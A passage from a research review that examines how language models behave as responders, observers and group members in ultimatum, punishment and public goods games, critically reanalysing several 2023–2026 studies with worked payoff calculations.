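Bin Tareaf classes the thresholds of Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-7B as having moved part of the way, and those of Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B as having moved in the wrong direction. Qwen3-32B had a threshold only in the altered game. The thresholds of Gemma2-9B, Qwen1.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not move, and the first two of these models rejected nearly every offer in the ordinary game. The remaining three models had no identifiable threshold in the altered game. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when it could have had 40, while Phi3-mini and Llama3.1-8B rejected offers too rarely and erratically to identify a threshold.

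Two of these labels are open to question. Qwen2.5-7B's threshold of 40 does maximize money. Rejecting an offer of 40 pays exactly as much as accepting it, so a responder who rejects offers up to 40 and accepts 45 loses nothing. Mistral-7B lowered its threshold from 50 to 45 when rejection became more attractive, which is the wrong direction for a response to that change. But 45 is closer to the best threshold, because the model had been rejecting far too much at 50.

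Qwen3-32B is Bin Tareaf's clearest example of a memorized boundary. In the altered game it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, although rejecting those two would have earned it 40 points. Accounts of human responders usually describe a similar cut-off, near a third of the sum. However, the evidence consists of only two offers, at which the model gave up 7 and 3 points. Assuming that the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection, a generous player might accept 33 and lose 7 points so that the proposer gets 67.

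The thresholds show differences that summary scores would have hidden. A model that rejected all nine offers in the altered game would earn 360 of the possible 375 points and make the better choice on six of the nine offers, a score of 0.67. The median model scored 0.61. A model that applied Qwen3-32B's threshold without error would score 0.78. That is high enough for Bin Tareaf's formula to class it as following the payoffs, even though he thinks Qwen3-32B was following the human script.

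### The best answer depends on what the responder wants

In the altered game, Bin Tareaf compares models with a responder who only wants money. People care about more than money, and he gives no human results for this version of the game. A model that departs from the money-maximizing threshold may still act as a fair-minded person would.

Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion shows how. A responder who accepts an offer of $x$ points, below 50, is behind the proposer by $100-2x$. The value of accepting is

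$$U_{\text{accept}} = x - \alpha(100-2x)$$

where $\alpha$ is again the dislike of earning less than the other player. Rejecting is worth 0 in the ordinary game. In the altered game it leaves the responder 40 points ahead, so it is worth

$$U_{\text{reject}} = 40 - 40\beta$$

where $\beta$ is the dislike of earning more.

For a responder with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the same weights as for the observer earlier, accepting an offer of $x$ is worth $3x - 100$. In the ordinary game, rejecting is worth 0, so this responder rejects 33 (worth −1 if accepted) and accepts 37 (worth 11). In the altered game, rejecting is worth 30, so they reject 40 (worth 20 if accepted) and accept 45 (worth 35). Their thresholds of 33 and 40 are the same as those of Qwen2.5-7B.

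Qwen3-14B also fits, with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$. In the ordinary game, a responder with these weights rejects an offer of 25 (worth −5) and accepts 30 (worth 6). In the altered game, rejecting is worth 20, so the responder rejects 33 (worth 12.6) and accepts 37 (worth 21.4). Both models that supposedly moved only part of the way could therefore be responding fully to the new payoffs while also giving weight to inequality.

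This does not show that either model has such preferences. With two free weights and two thresholds to match, some fits will happen by chance. But inequity aversion cannot explain every result. Making rejection more profitable can never lower an inequity-averse responder's threshold, so no weights explain why Qwen2.5-14B's threshold fell from 33 to 10. An inequity-averse responder would also never reject an equal split, which Mistral-7B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen1.5-7B seem to have done in the ordinary game.

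On this reading, perhaps only three of the twelve models responded sensibly to the altered payoffs, compared with one by Bin Tareaf's count. Running the altered game with people would show which of the three responds most like them.

Reasoning may explain R1-Distill's success, since it was the only model in the set trained to write out its reasoning. Tak and colleagues provide some support for this. Across several families of models, they found that reasoning before answering made choices more consistent and pushed models towards the option with the highest expected value. In an ordinary ultimatum game, that tendency would mean accepting every offer.

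But DeepSeek-R1 itself gave up about 209 of its 600 points to punish dividers in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so reasoning evidently does not always make a model keep its money when it could punish. Tak and colleagues measured this tendency in gambles, where no other player had behaved unfairly. In SILICA's altered game, rejecting any offer below 40 serves both self-interest and punishment, so R1-Distill could have rejected those offers for either reason. Its acceptance of 40 and 45 is more informative, because an agent that punished every unequal split would have rejected both.

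Bin Tareaf also switched off the optional reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models. Rerunning the schedule with it switched on would let researchers compare the same model's answers with and without reasoning, which they can't do with a single reasoning model.

### Newer models and other ways of asking

The models in SILICA are small, and several are old. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including the much more capable GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Affonso recorded rejections in the ultimatum game, but the article reports only the offers. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50% of the sum, close to the human average of 40%, and OpenAI's newest models offered less.

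The offers a model makes are only indirect evidence of which offers it would reject. A proposer may offer 45% out of fairness or to reduce the risk of rejection, and in either case the offer doesn't show whether the same model would accept 20% as a responder.

Affonso gives more direct evidence that newer models do not tolerate all bad treatment. In repeated cooperation games such as the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after the other player had cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after the other player had defected. The figures were 62.8% and 0.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 64.8% and 4.8% for GPT-5.4.

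Refusing to cooperate is not costly punishment, though, because defecting in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma earns more whatever the other player does. A model can therefore retaliate and serve its own interest at once, whereas a responder who rejects 20 points gives them up. The newest models in Affonso's study also played each combination of game and opponent only once, so their individual rates are imprecise.

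How researchers ask the question may also matter. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) describes a prompt in which the model accepts or rejects a stated offer out of 100 tokens. In the prompts in *BehaviorBench* (2026) and *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026), the responder instead gives the smallest amount it would accept out of \$100.

Asking a model for the minimum offer it would accept is efficient because one number replaces a separate answer to each possible offer. But this works only if the model has a threshold and would stick to it. Bin Tareaf found no threshold for Phi3-mini or Llama3.1-8B in the altered game, yet either model could still name a figure such as \$30 when asked. That figure might come from what the model has read about people and have little to do with how it would respond to an actual offer of \$30. Asking the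 same model for its minimum and also making it specific offers would show whether the stated minimum predicts its decisions.

Seemingly trivial details of a prompt can also affect a model's behavior. In SILICA, presenting the same information differently changed the average offers of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B by almost half of the sum being divided. Each version was tested in only two runs of fifty games, and the result concerns offers, not rejections. Still, it is a reason to be wary of a rejection rate measured with a single prompt. The earlier experiments on emotion showed that prompts that induce sadness or disgust also raise rejection rates.

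### Victims and observers

As responders, models do not generally punish more than people. Text-davinci-003 recommended rejection far less often than people reject, and Qwen3-8B never rejected an offer. Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B had rejection thresholds of 25 to 33 points in the ordinary game, around the usual human range. Gemma2-9B, Qwen1.5-7B and Mistral-7B rejected too many offers, including equal splits. Their behaviour resembles GPT-3.5-turbo's erratic punishment in Liu and colleagues' game more than DeepSeek-V3's strict enforcement of equality.

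This weakens the claim that language models over-punish in general, but not the result for observers. None of these studies tested the same model in both roles. The observers in Liu and colleagues' experiment also had to rate their emotions, which made all four models more punitive, while Bin Tareaf's responders were not asked for such ratings. Some of the apparent effect of role may therefore come from differences in the models or the prompts.

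Whether a model is the victim or an observer could still affect how much it punishes. A responder who rejects an offer loses all their earnings for that round, while an observer who gives up 3 of 10 points to punish keeps 7. A model might also have learned from its training text that defending a stranger is admirable and that turning down money out of resentment is foolish. If so, it would punish more as an observer than as a victim, the reverse of the human pattern.

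Testing this would require the same model to respond to the same splits as both an observer and a victim, under the same terms for punishing. In each role, for example, it could see a 20:10 division and have 10 points to spend and the same fine to impose. In the ultimatum game, rejecting an offer always means giving up the amount offered, so this comparison needs a dictator game in which the victim can spend points to punish, as in Zurich. DeepSeek-V3 would be a good model to start with, because it punished so consistently as an observer. Whether it also punished nearly every unequal split as a victim would show if its rule applies to unequal splits in general or only to unfairness towards others.

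## Repeated group games in which agents can fine one another

When the same players meet again, a player can earn back the points spent on a fine. In Fehr and Gächter's public goods game, every point in the shared pool returns 0.4 points to each of the four players. Suppose that in a version where each point spent on a fine takes 3 from its target, one player spends 2 points fining a free rider, who then contributes 5 more points in every later round. The punisher gains 2 points per round, so they break even after one round and profit from the second onward. A fine in the last round earns nothing back because no contributions follow it.

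The group as a whole takes longer to benefit and comes out ahead only from the third round. The fine destroys 8 points, 2 from the punisher and 6 from the target, while the extra contributions add 3 points per round to the group's total. The two other players also gain 2 points per round without losing any to the fine, so each has a reason to leave the fining to someone else.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, an observer could gain nothing from punishing. In a repeated game, we can also judge fines by whether they raise contributions. Whether they do depends on how often agents fine one another, whom they fine, and how much they spend on fines.

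### More fines, lower contributions

Bin Tareaf included this game in SILICA, the August 2026 test of small open-weight models described earlier. Four agents running on the same model played ten rounds under the rules of the example above, with or without the option to fine. An agent could spend up to 10 points on fining each target.

Across models, agents bought fines in a median of 97% of runs and spent a median of 2.5 points per agent per round. The option to fine reliably lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by up to 10.6 of the 20 points. Across eleven models, contributions tended to fall further when agents spent more on fines (rank correlation −0.84). In Fehr and Gächter's stable human groups, by contrast, players contributed 15 tokens more in the last round when they could punish one another.

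The 97% counts runs, not decisions. A run gives agents 40 opportunities to fine (four agents in ten rounds), and a single fine is enough for the run to count. If agents fined independently at each opportunity with probability $q$, the share of runs with at least one fine would be

$$1-(1-q)^{40}$$

which reaches 97% when $q$ is only about 8%. The figure is therefore not comparable with the 82% of rounds in which DeepSeek-V3 punished as an observer.

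At the median, an agent spends 2.5 points on fines and takes 7.5 from the others, so the group loses 10 points per agent per round. Full cooperation would earn each agent only 12 points more than no cooperation, so the fines cancel most of the possible gain from cooperating.

Bin Tareaf concludes that groups of agents respond to punishment in the opposite way from people, but the correlation has other possible explanations. Low contributions may provoke fines as well as result from them. Most models also had much more room to lower their contributions than to raise them. Without fines, eight of the eleven ended the game contributing at least 78% of their points, compared with a human benchmark of 15%.

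Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B agents never bought a fine, and their contributions were the same with and without the option to fine. They probably bought none because there seem to have been no free riders to fine, rather than out of restraint. Without the option, Qwen3-14B agents consistently gave half of their points and Qwen3-8B agents gave all of theirs. Qwen3-4B agents also gave everything when they could not fine, yet they bought at least some fines when they could. Unless the option made some of them contribute less, they fined players who had given everything.

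SILICA's human benchmark for punishment comes only from Fehr and Gächter's experiment. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) uses a broader human dataset, by Alsobay and colleagues, with hundreds of public goods games. The games vary in group size, length, the return on contributions and whether players can punish one another. Comparing models with these games would show how far the human effect depends on the rules.

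### Whom the agents fine

Fines can discourage free riding only if free riders receive them. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) measured whether they did in nearly the same game, using six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Level-k theory sorts players by how many steps of other people's reasoning they anticipate. Teo argues that a model keeps its starting level throughout the game. Without fines, average contributions rose slightly from round to round at every model size, while those of people in St. Gallen fell by 0.91 tokens per round.

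To find out whom agents fined, Teo regressed the penalty points a player received on what that player had contributed. A slope of 0.5 means that a player who contributed 10 more tokens received 5 more penalty points. A negative slope means that low contributors received more points. The table also shows the average number of tokens contributed in the last round.

| Parameters (billions) | Last round, no fines | Last round, with fines | Slope, all rounds | Slope, first round |
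|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

Over the whole game, three of the six models fined generous players more than free riders, and two fined both groups almost equally. Only the largest model fined free riders more. The option to fine lowered contributions at every model size, whereas in the human studies that Teo cites, the option raised contributions from about 3 tokens to 15. Some people also punish high contributors, and Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found in 2008 that the extent of this varies across societies.

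The slopes also show whether the fines made contributing worthwhile. An extra token in the pool costs its contributor 0.6 tokens, and each penalty point takes away 3. Contributing therefore pays only if the slope is below −0.2, meaning that each extra token avoids more than 0.2 penalty points. If the slope counts all the points a player receives in a round, the 32-billion model's fines just meet this condition. Among the 7-billion agents, an extra token cost its contributor 0.6 tokens directly and about 1.6 in additional fines.

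This suggests another explanation for the falling contributions in SILICA. Agents may have fined others for giving a lot, and those agents sensibly responded by giving less. Bin Tareaf's main results show how much agents spent but not whom they fined, but he has published the transcripts, so other researchers could run Teo's regression on them.

The smaller models may have given generous players larger fines without any hostility toward them. Teo's prompt lists each player's contribution in a line such as "Member A: put 14 in the pot" and asks for a number from 0 to 10 for each member. A model that tends to write high numbers for players with high contributions would produce a positive slope. Describing the contributions in words would be a simple way to test this explanation.

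In human groups, free riders who have been fined may punish high contributors in retaliation. Teo therefore correlated the fines an agent received in one round with those it imposed in the next. The correlations were close to zero, between −0.13 and 0.12, and Teo takes this to mean that the agents do not retaliate. But the prompt for fining, as Teo prints it, shows only the current round's contributions, so an agent has no record of earlier fines to retaliate for. The printed prompt for contributing lists past contributions and earnings, but not fines. An agent could at most notice that it had earned less than expected, which also makes the experiment a weak test of whether fines deter free riding.

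Teo treats the targeting results as secondary and in need of replication. The models that punished generous players most reportedly did so from the first round, but the 7-billion-parameter model started by fining low contributors. The answer-reading software also recorded a zero whenever it failed to find a number. Teo expects this to have little effect on the slopes, but zeros scattered at random would pull them towards zero.

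On this evidence, frequent fining among agents is not well targeted, though the direct evidence on whom agents fine comes from a single family of models. Even the one model that fined the right players did so only weakly, and its groups contributed slightly less with fines than without.

### The name of the fine

Teo also varied the name of the penalty while keeping its price and effect the same. The prompt offered to let agents "punish" one another, "deduct" from one another, "charge" fees or "assign points". If the word "punishment" had provoked resentment, contributions should have been lower under that name. Instead they were the highest of the four at 1.5, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the lowest at 7 billion. (Teo did not report this comparison for the other two sizes.)

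Teo concludes that the sanction's cost, rather than the connotations of its name, lowers contributions. His figures only partly support this, because contributions show no visible pattern by how emotional the name is, but the choice of name still made a large difference. In the last round, agents on the 14-billion-parameter model gave 10.7 tokens when the sanction was called "punishment" and 5.9 when it was called "points". That 4.8-token gap is twice the largest drop Teo found from introducing fines at all, which he measured with the "deduction" wording. When the sanction was called "fees", agents on the 7-billion-parameter model gave slightly more than they did without fines. Teo gives no margins of error for these differences, so some could be due to chance.

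Teo measured contributions, so the comparison does not show whether agents fine one another less when the penalty is called a fee. Comparing the fines would test more directly whether the word "punishment" encourages agents to punish.

Other details of the setup also matter. Teo and Bin Tareaf both tested the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 without fines, using the same endowment and return. By the end of Teo's game, the smaller model was contributing more than the larger one, 15.6 tokens compared with 12.5. By the end of SILICA, it was contributing less, about 9.6 compared with 15.8.

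### Agents that prefer rewards

Results differ when agents can reward one another. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play fifteen rounds in early 2025. In each round, an agent first chose between a community that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Members of the community with sanctions could spend an extra 20 tokens to reward or punish one another. A reward cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost 1 and took 3 from the recipient.

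All the models rewarded more often than they punished, whereas people in the 2006 experiment that the researchers adapted punished 1.66 times for every reward. Contributions and earnings in the table are averages in tokens per round, and free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The last column is a rough estimate, explained below.

| | Contribution | Free riders (%) | Punishments per reward | Earnings | Spent on punishment |
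|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0 | 0.50 | 41.4 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 | 0.05 | 45.7 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0 | 0.06 | 46.8 | 1.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 | 0.60 | 39.8 | 0.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51 | 0.08 | 43.5 | 0.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7 | 0.22 | 43.7 | 0.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 | 0.71 | 41.5 | 1.3 |
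| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30 | 0.88 | 37.0 | 2.6 |

DeepSeek-V3 agents in the group game gave about twenty rewards for every punishment, although the model enforced equal splits most strictly in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The two teams probably used different versions of the model. Also, the observer in Liu and colleagues' experiment could only punish or do nothing, and hardly any of the DeepSeek-V3 agents in the group game were free riders. Still, the contrast suggests that how often a model punishes depends heavily on whether it can respond in another way.

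A low ratio doesn't necessarily mean little punishment. Without any sanctions, an agent's average earnings would be 40 tokens plus 0.6 for every token contributed. Rewards do not change the group's total, because the giver loses what the recipient gains, but each token spent on punishment lowers it by 4. Without punishment, DeepSeek-V3 should therefore have earned about 48.6 tokens, but it earned 45.7, which implies that agents spent about 0.7 tokens per round on punishment. By the same calculation, Llama-3.3-70B spent more on punishment than o1-mini did, despite its far lower ratio.

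With o3-mini, agents set to higher reasoning effort contributed more, punished more and earned less. At high effort, they earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The researchers ran the high-effort setting only once, as they did o1-preview, so more runs are needed to test the trend.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasize that reasoning models cooperated less than the others. This is clearest for o1-mini, which joined the sanctioning community only 28% of the time and whose stated reasoning was that contributing nothing maximized its own payoff. It is less true of o3-mini, which at medium reasoning effort always chose the sanctioning community and never free-rode, but contributed about half of its tokens regardless of what happened.

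The researchers had not told the agents what to aim for, so o1-mini seems to have defaulted to maximizing its own earnings. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested a related instruction in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*. In their adaptation of Fehr and Gächter's game, telling agents to maximize their final earnings left contributions near zero, even though the agents could punish one another. Adding a sentence about disliking inequality to each agent's description could raise or lower cooperation, depending on the wording.

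### Rules that agents vote for

Agents can also write the rules themselves. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) placed six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, in three environments: a grid with resources to gather, a trading market and a public goods game. Every ten turns, the agents could propose rules and adopt them by majority vote. The paper reports that in 30 runs no agent proposed costly peer punishment, a rule under which agents pay to reduce another agent's earnings.

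In 29 of the 30 runs, the agents adopted penalties of another kind, such as an automatic deduction for anyone who contributed too little. No individual agent had to pay to impose these penalties, and the simulation did not carry them out. The agents read the rule and decided whether to comply.

This result is limited because only ten of the 30 runs used the public goods game, the only environment in which agents could punish others at their own expense. The keyword search also covered only the rules that agents adopted, so it would miss proposals they voted down. Agents also did not need a rule permitting punishment, since the game already allowed it.

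The agents seem to have punished one another only a little. The paper's appendix defines conflict in this game as the share of tokens spent on punishment and reports it as zero in every run. But the overall scores in the runs without any rules are slightly too low for that, and imply that agents spent about 2% of their tokens on punishment. These agents also ended up slightly poorer than if nobody had contributed or punished.

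Niranjani and colleagues compared the voted rules with a set produced by an automated search, in which a language model repeatedly revised the rules and kept those that scored well. The search did produce a punishment rule, which required agents to spend one token punishing a player who contributed less than the maximum, and no more than one token per round. Groups with the evolved rules earned almost as much as the game allowed. The researchers attribute much of their advantage over groups with the voted rules to punishment. But the first evolved rule required every agent to contribute all 10 tokens, and the scores imply that agents hardly ever had to punish. Rerunning the game without the punishment rule would show whether the threat of punishment raised earnings.

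The search was also more likely to produce rules that used punishment. The researchers asked the model that rated candidate rules whether the rules used punishment strategically, but they did not mention punishment in the instructions for deliberation. When they changed the game so that contributions destroyed wealth, agents with the evolved rules kept contributing and did worse than agents that had voted on their own rules.

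Other agents have called for sanctions more readily. In a transcript from *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), an agent in the first round of a public goods game suggested inspecting suspicious players and wrote that "we should vote penalties decisively". This is a single exchange, and the agent proposed a collective penalty, much like the ones GPT-OSS-120B agents adopted.

Two other designs could separate support for punishment from willingness to pay for it. In a task from *M3-BENCH* (2026), five agents vote on a minimum contribution and the size of fines, and can then pay 1 point to fine another agent. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes agents that share a resource, vote on a norm written in their own words, and then each decide whom to punish for breaking it. Comparing votes with fines in such games would show whether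 models that avoid writing punishment into their rules also avoid using it.

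## Tests that change what a choice costs

The agents in these games aren't paid, so low cost sensitivity is only a pattern in their answers, which could have several causes. The price may have no effect on the answer, or the agent may give it little weight. The agent may also be playing the role of an indignant bystander who wouldn't mind paying.

A few additions to the game that Liu and colleagues used would help to distinguish these explanations. An agent that overlooks how many points punishment takes should answer incorrectly when asked how many it would have left after punishing. An agent that gives points little weight would answer correctly, but it would also spend them on things unrelated to fairness, such as using 9 points to change the color of the next screen. An agent that is playing a character should behave differently when the character changes. If the prompt says that the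 player needs every point to pay the rent, the agent should start to punish less often as punishment takes more points.

An agent might get the sum right, refuse to spend points on the color, and still punish no matter how many points it had to give up. Such an agent would care about its points but value punishment more. The existing data can't distinguish this from indifference to points, because observers could spend points only on punishment.

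### Why a rate near 100% reveals so little

The following punishment rates are invented, in per cent:

| | Price of 1 point | Price of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 50 | 20 |
| Agent | 99.8 | 99.0 |

The person's rate falls by 7.5 percentage points for each extra point of price, and the agent's by 0.2. The agent seems hardly to care about cost. But suppose that both players choose according to

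$$P(\text{punish}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(B-wc)}}$$

where $c$ is the price, $w$ is the weight the player gives to each point, and $B$ is how much the player values punishing. The person's odds of punishing fall from 1 to 1/4 over four points of price, so $w = \ln(4)/4$, or about 0.35. The agent's row comes from exactly the same $w$. Only $B$ differs, at 6.35 for the agent and 0.35 for the person. They weigh cost equally, and the agent simply has a much stronger inclination to punish.

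An agent with $B = 6$ that ignored the price ($w = 0$) would punish 99.8% of the time at both prices. In a thousand decisions at 5 points, it would decline to punish two or three times, while the agent that weighs cost would decline about ten times. Sixty rounds are far too few to reveal this difference, and a few random errors in the answers would hide it even in a longer game. If an agent punishes every time, any value of $w$ fits its choices as long as $B$ is large enough. Comparing odds instead of percentage points doesn't help much, because the odds depend on the few times the agent declines.

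The remedy is to raise the price until the agent stops punishing. The invented agent would punish half the time at a price of about 18 points, more than an observer with 10 points can pay. DeepSeek-V3 still punished nearly every unequal split at 9 points, the highest price in the experiment, so we know only that its switching point is higher than that. Giving the observer more points would allow higher prices. Reducing the fine from the divider's whole earnings to a point or two could also lower the punishment rate enough for changes in price to affect it.

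A punishment rate near zero causes the same problem. Qwen-2.5-7B rarely punished in Zhou and colleagues' punishment game, and they concluded that it was insensitive to both unfairness and cost. But a player who cared intensely about cost could also have a rate that stayed near zero.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a test in which a model makes ten choices between $p$ tokens for itself and 10 tokens for a non-profit that supports an environmental cause. The value of $p$ at which the model stops donating shows what the donation is worth to it in tokens. Replacing the donation with a fine on an unfair divider would show what punishment is worth to it. The title also suggests that a model's errors need to be estimated together with its preferences. Otherwise, an agent that sometimes answers at random could be mistaken for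 one that weighs cost.

### What larger sums do to people

Steffen Andersen and colleagues published the best-known evidence on stakes in 2011, from an ultimatum experiment in villages in northeast India. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) reports that 916 people played for one of four sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. As the sum grew, proposers offered a smaller share of it and responders became less likely to reject low offers. According to a 2019 review, the sample was too small to show whether this holds for people in general.

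Even the smallest stake in India was worth more than an hour's work, whereas people in Liu and colleagues' experiment risked at most 0.09 RMB per decision. If observers respond to stakes as the responders in India did, people playing for much larger sums would punish in fewer than 35% of rounds. A model that ignored the stakes would then look even more punitive by comparison.

The villagers played for real money at every stake, so their choices don't show how people behave when the money is imaginary, which is closer to an unpaid agent's situation. The participants playing for fractions of a yuan came nearer to that situation, and they still responded strongly to the price. People playing for points with no cash value would be a fairer comparison for the models than either group.

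### Ten models and up to 200,000 rupees

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc had ten models play the proposer, using the original instructions with small additions. They kept the four sums and added a fifth of 200,000 rupees. The models played both the ultimatum game and the dictator game, and were told that the player already had either nothing or 493 rupees. Each model answered 150 times for every combination of sum, game and starting wealth, making 3,000 decisions. The table shows each model's average ultimatum offer at stakes of up to 20,000 rupees, and whether it offered more than it gave as a dictator.

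| | Average offer (%) | More than as dictator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | no |
| GPT-4o | 34 | no |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28 | yes |
| GPT-4 | 23 | no |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20 | yes |
| People in India | 19 | not tested |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6 | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 | no |

(One passage of the paper counts Kimi K1.5 among the models that offered more than people, which its average of 6% contradicts.)

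Only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a steadily smaller share as the stakes rose. DeepSeek-R1's share stayed flat at stakes above 20 rupees, and the other eight models' shares moved up and down. A regression showed a downward trend in most models, but a weaker one than in people. The human average is also low for an ultimatum game. The original instructions included advice that the smallest offer would leave the proposer with the most money if the responder wanted only money, and the models received the same advice.

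DeepSeek-R1 followed that advice closely. As a dictator it gave away almost nothing, and its most common ultimatum offer was a single rupee. Yet agents running on DeepSeek-R1 gave up about a third of their points to punish when they were observers in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, and one team told it how to earn the most while the other told it which split was fair. Still, DeepSeek-R1 does not seem indifferent to money in general. The weight it gives its own earnings seems to depend heavily on its role and instructions.

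Nine of the ten models offered a smaller share when the prompt said they had an initial wealth of 493 rupees, although the difference was very small in three of them. Andersen and colleagues found no such effect in people. The models were therefore using the amounts in the prompt, which counts against the idea that they overlook money, but they weren't using them as people do.

Another version of the ultimatum prompt repeated the instruction to respond as a human. This made seven models more generous, including several that already offered more than people did. If these models were playing a character, it was someone kinder than the average villager. An agent told to be a human observer might likewise play someone more indignant than the average participant.

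All of this concerns proposers. Polachek and colleagues did not test whether a model would reject an offer of 10% of 200,000 rupees as readily as 10% of 20 rupees.

### Changing the stakes is different from changing the price

A model can ignore the size of the stakes and still be calculating costs correctly. Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026), in *Exploit or conform?*, provide an example with three open models, Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Muse Glimmer 30B. In one of their games, both players receive \$3 if at least one of them cooperates. Cooperating costs \$1.50, which the players share if both do it. If the other player cooperates with probability $q$, the expected earnings are

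$$\text{cooperate: } 1.5 + 0.75q \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } 3q$$

A player who only wants money should therefore defect once $q$ exceeds two thirds. The prompt gave the percentage of the community who believed that cooperating was good. In the plainest version of the prompt, which didn't mention conforming, cooperation collapsed in all three models when that percentage reached about 67. The models apparently treated the percentage as the probability that the other player would cooperate, and calculated which choice paid more.

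Multiplying every payoff by 1,000 leaves the switching point at two thirds, so a player who only wants money has no reason to choose differently. But a player who also wants to conform does have a reason, because \$3,000 should outweigh other people's approval more easily than \$3. Klingborg and colleagues expected larger payoffs to weaken the influence of prompts that said the player cared about conforming, but they found no clear systematic effect. They point out that stakes have only modest effects on people too, so whether the models' behavior is a flaw depends on whether it is compared with people or with the theory.

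In the third-party punishment game, multiplying every amount by 1,000 would likewise leave the price at the same fraction of the observer's endowment. A constant punishment rate would show only that the agent responded to the fraction rather than the amount, not that it ignored the price. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) contains prompts that multiply the stakes by 10, 100 and 1,000, and a version that removes the wording about incentives. Removing that wording is the more useful test here, because if agents punished just as often without it, the promise of payment was not what made them hold back.

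### How much a model will pay to give

Economists measure generosity by changing the price of giving. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, had GPT-3.5-turbo divide 100 points between itself and another person 25 times, with a different exchange rate between points and payoffs for each of them every time. They repeated this 100 times and gave the same tasks to people drawn from a sample of 347 Americans. They then estimated the utility function

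$$U = \left[\alpha x_s^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)x_o^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

where $x_s$ is the player's own payoff and $x_o$ is the other person's. The weight $\alpha$ is 1 for someone purely selfish and 0.5 for someone who values both payoffs equally. The closer $\rho$ is to 1, the more readily the player shifts points to whichever payoff is cheaper. The estimates were $\alpha = 0.512$ and $\rho = 0.520$ for the model, and $\alpha = 0.735$ and $\rho = 0.330$ for people.

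The function also predicts how a player should respond to prices. If $p_s$ and $p_o$ are the prices of the two payoffs in points, the best choice satisfies

$$\frac{x_s}{x_o} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{p_o}{p_s}\right)^{1/(1-\rho)}$$

The estimates for GPT-3.5 imply that it spends about 48 of its 100 points on the other person when prices are equal, and 30 when giving is twice as expensive. The corresponding figures for people are 18 and 13. GPT-3.5 therefore gave more than people did on this task and responded more strongly to the price, whereas its later version responded less strongly than people did when punishing.

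Chen and colleagues also report a rank correlation between relative prices and relative payoffs of −0.951 for the model and −0.681 for people. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a player who ignored the exchange rates and always put 50 points on each side would score −1. Fifty points buy less of whatever has become more expensive. The estimate of $\rho$ is more informative. A player who never moved points between the two sides would have a $\rho$ of 0, so the model's value of 0.52 implies that it moved points toward the cheaper payoff.

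That response depended on how the researchers worded the price. They first stated it as the number of units one point would buy. When they stated it as the number of points one unit would cost, the correlation rose to +0.267, so the model tended to buy more of the payoff that had become more expensive. A consistency score, which is 1 if a single set of preferences can explain all 25 choices, fell from 0.997 to 0.698. Having the model choose from eleven listed options also weakened the correlation, to −0.519. These changes disrupted people's choices less. With the original wording, the model had answered every test question about the rules correctly, so a correct answer about the price doesn't guarantee that the model will use it sensibly in another format.

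GPT-3.5 may therefore have tended to punish more as the price rose because it misread prices, not because it gave money little weight. But this is a 2023 result from an old model, and the wording might affect newer models less.

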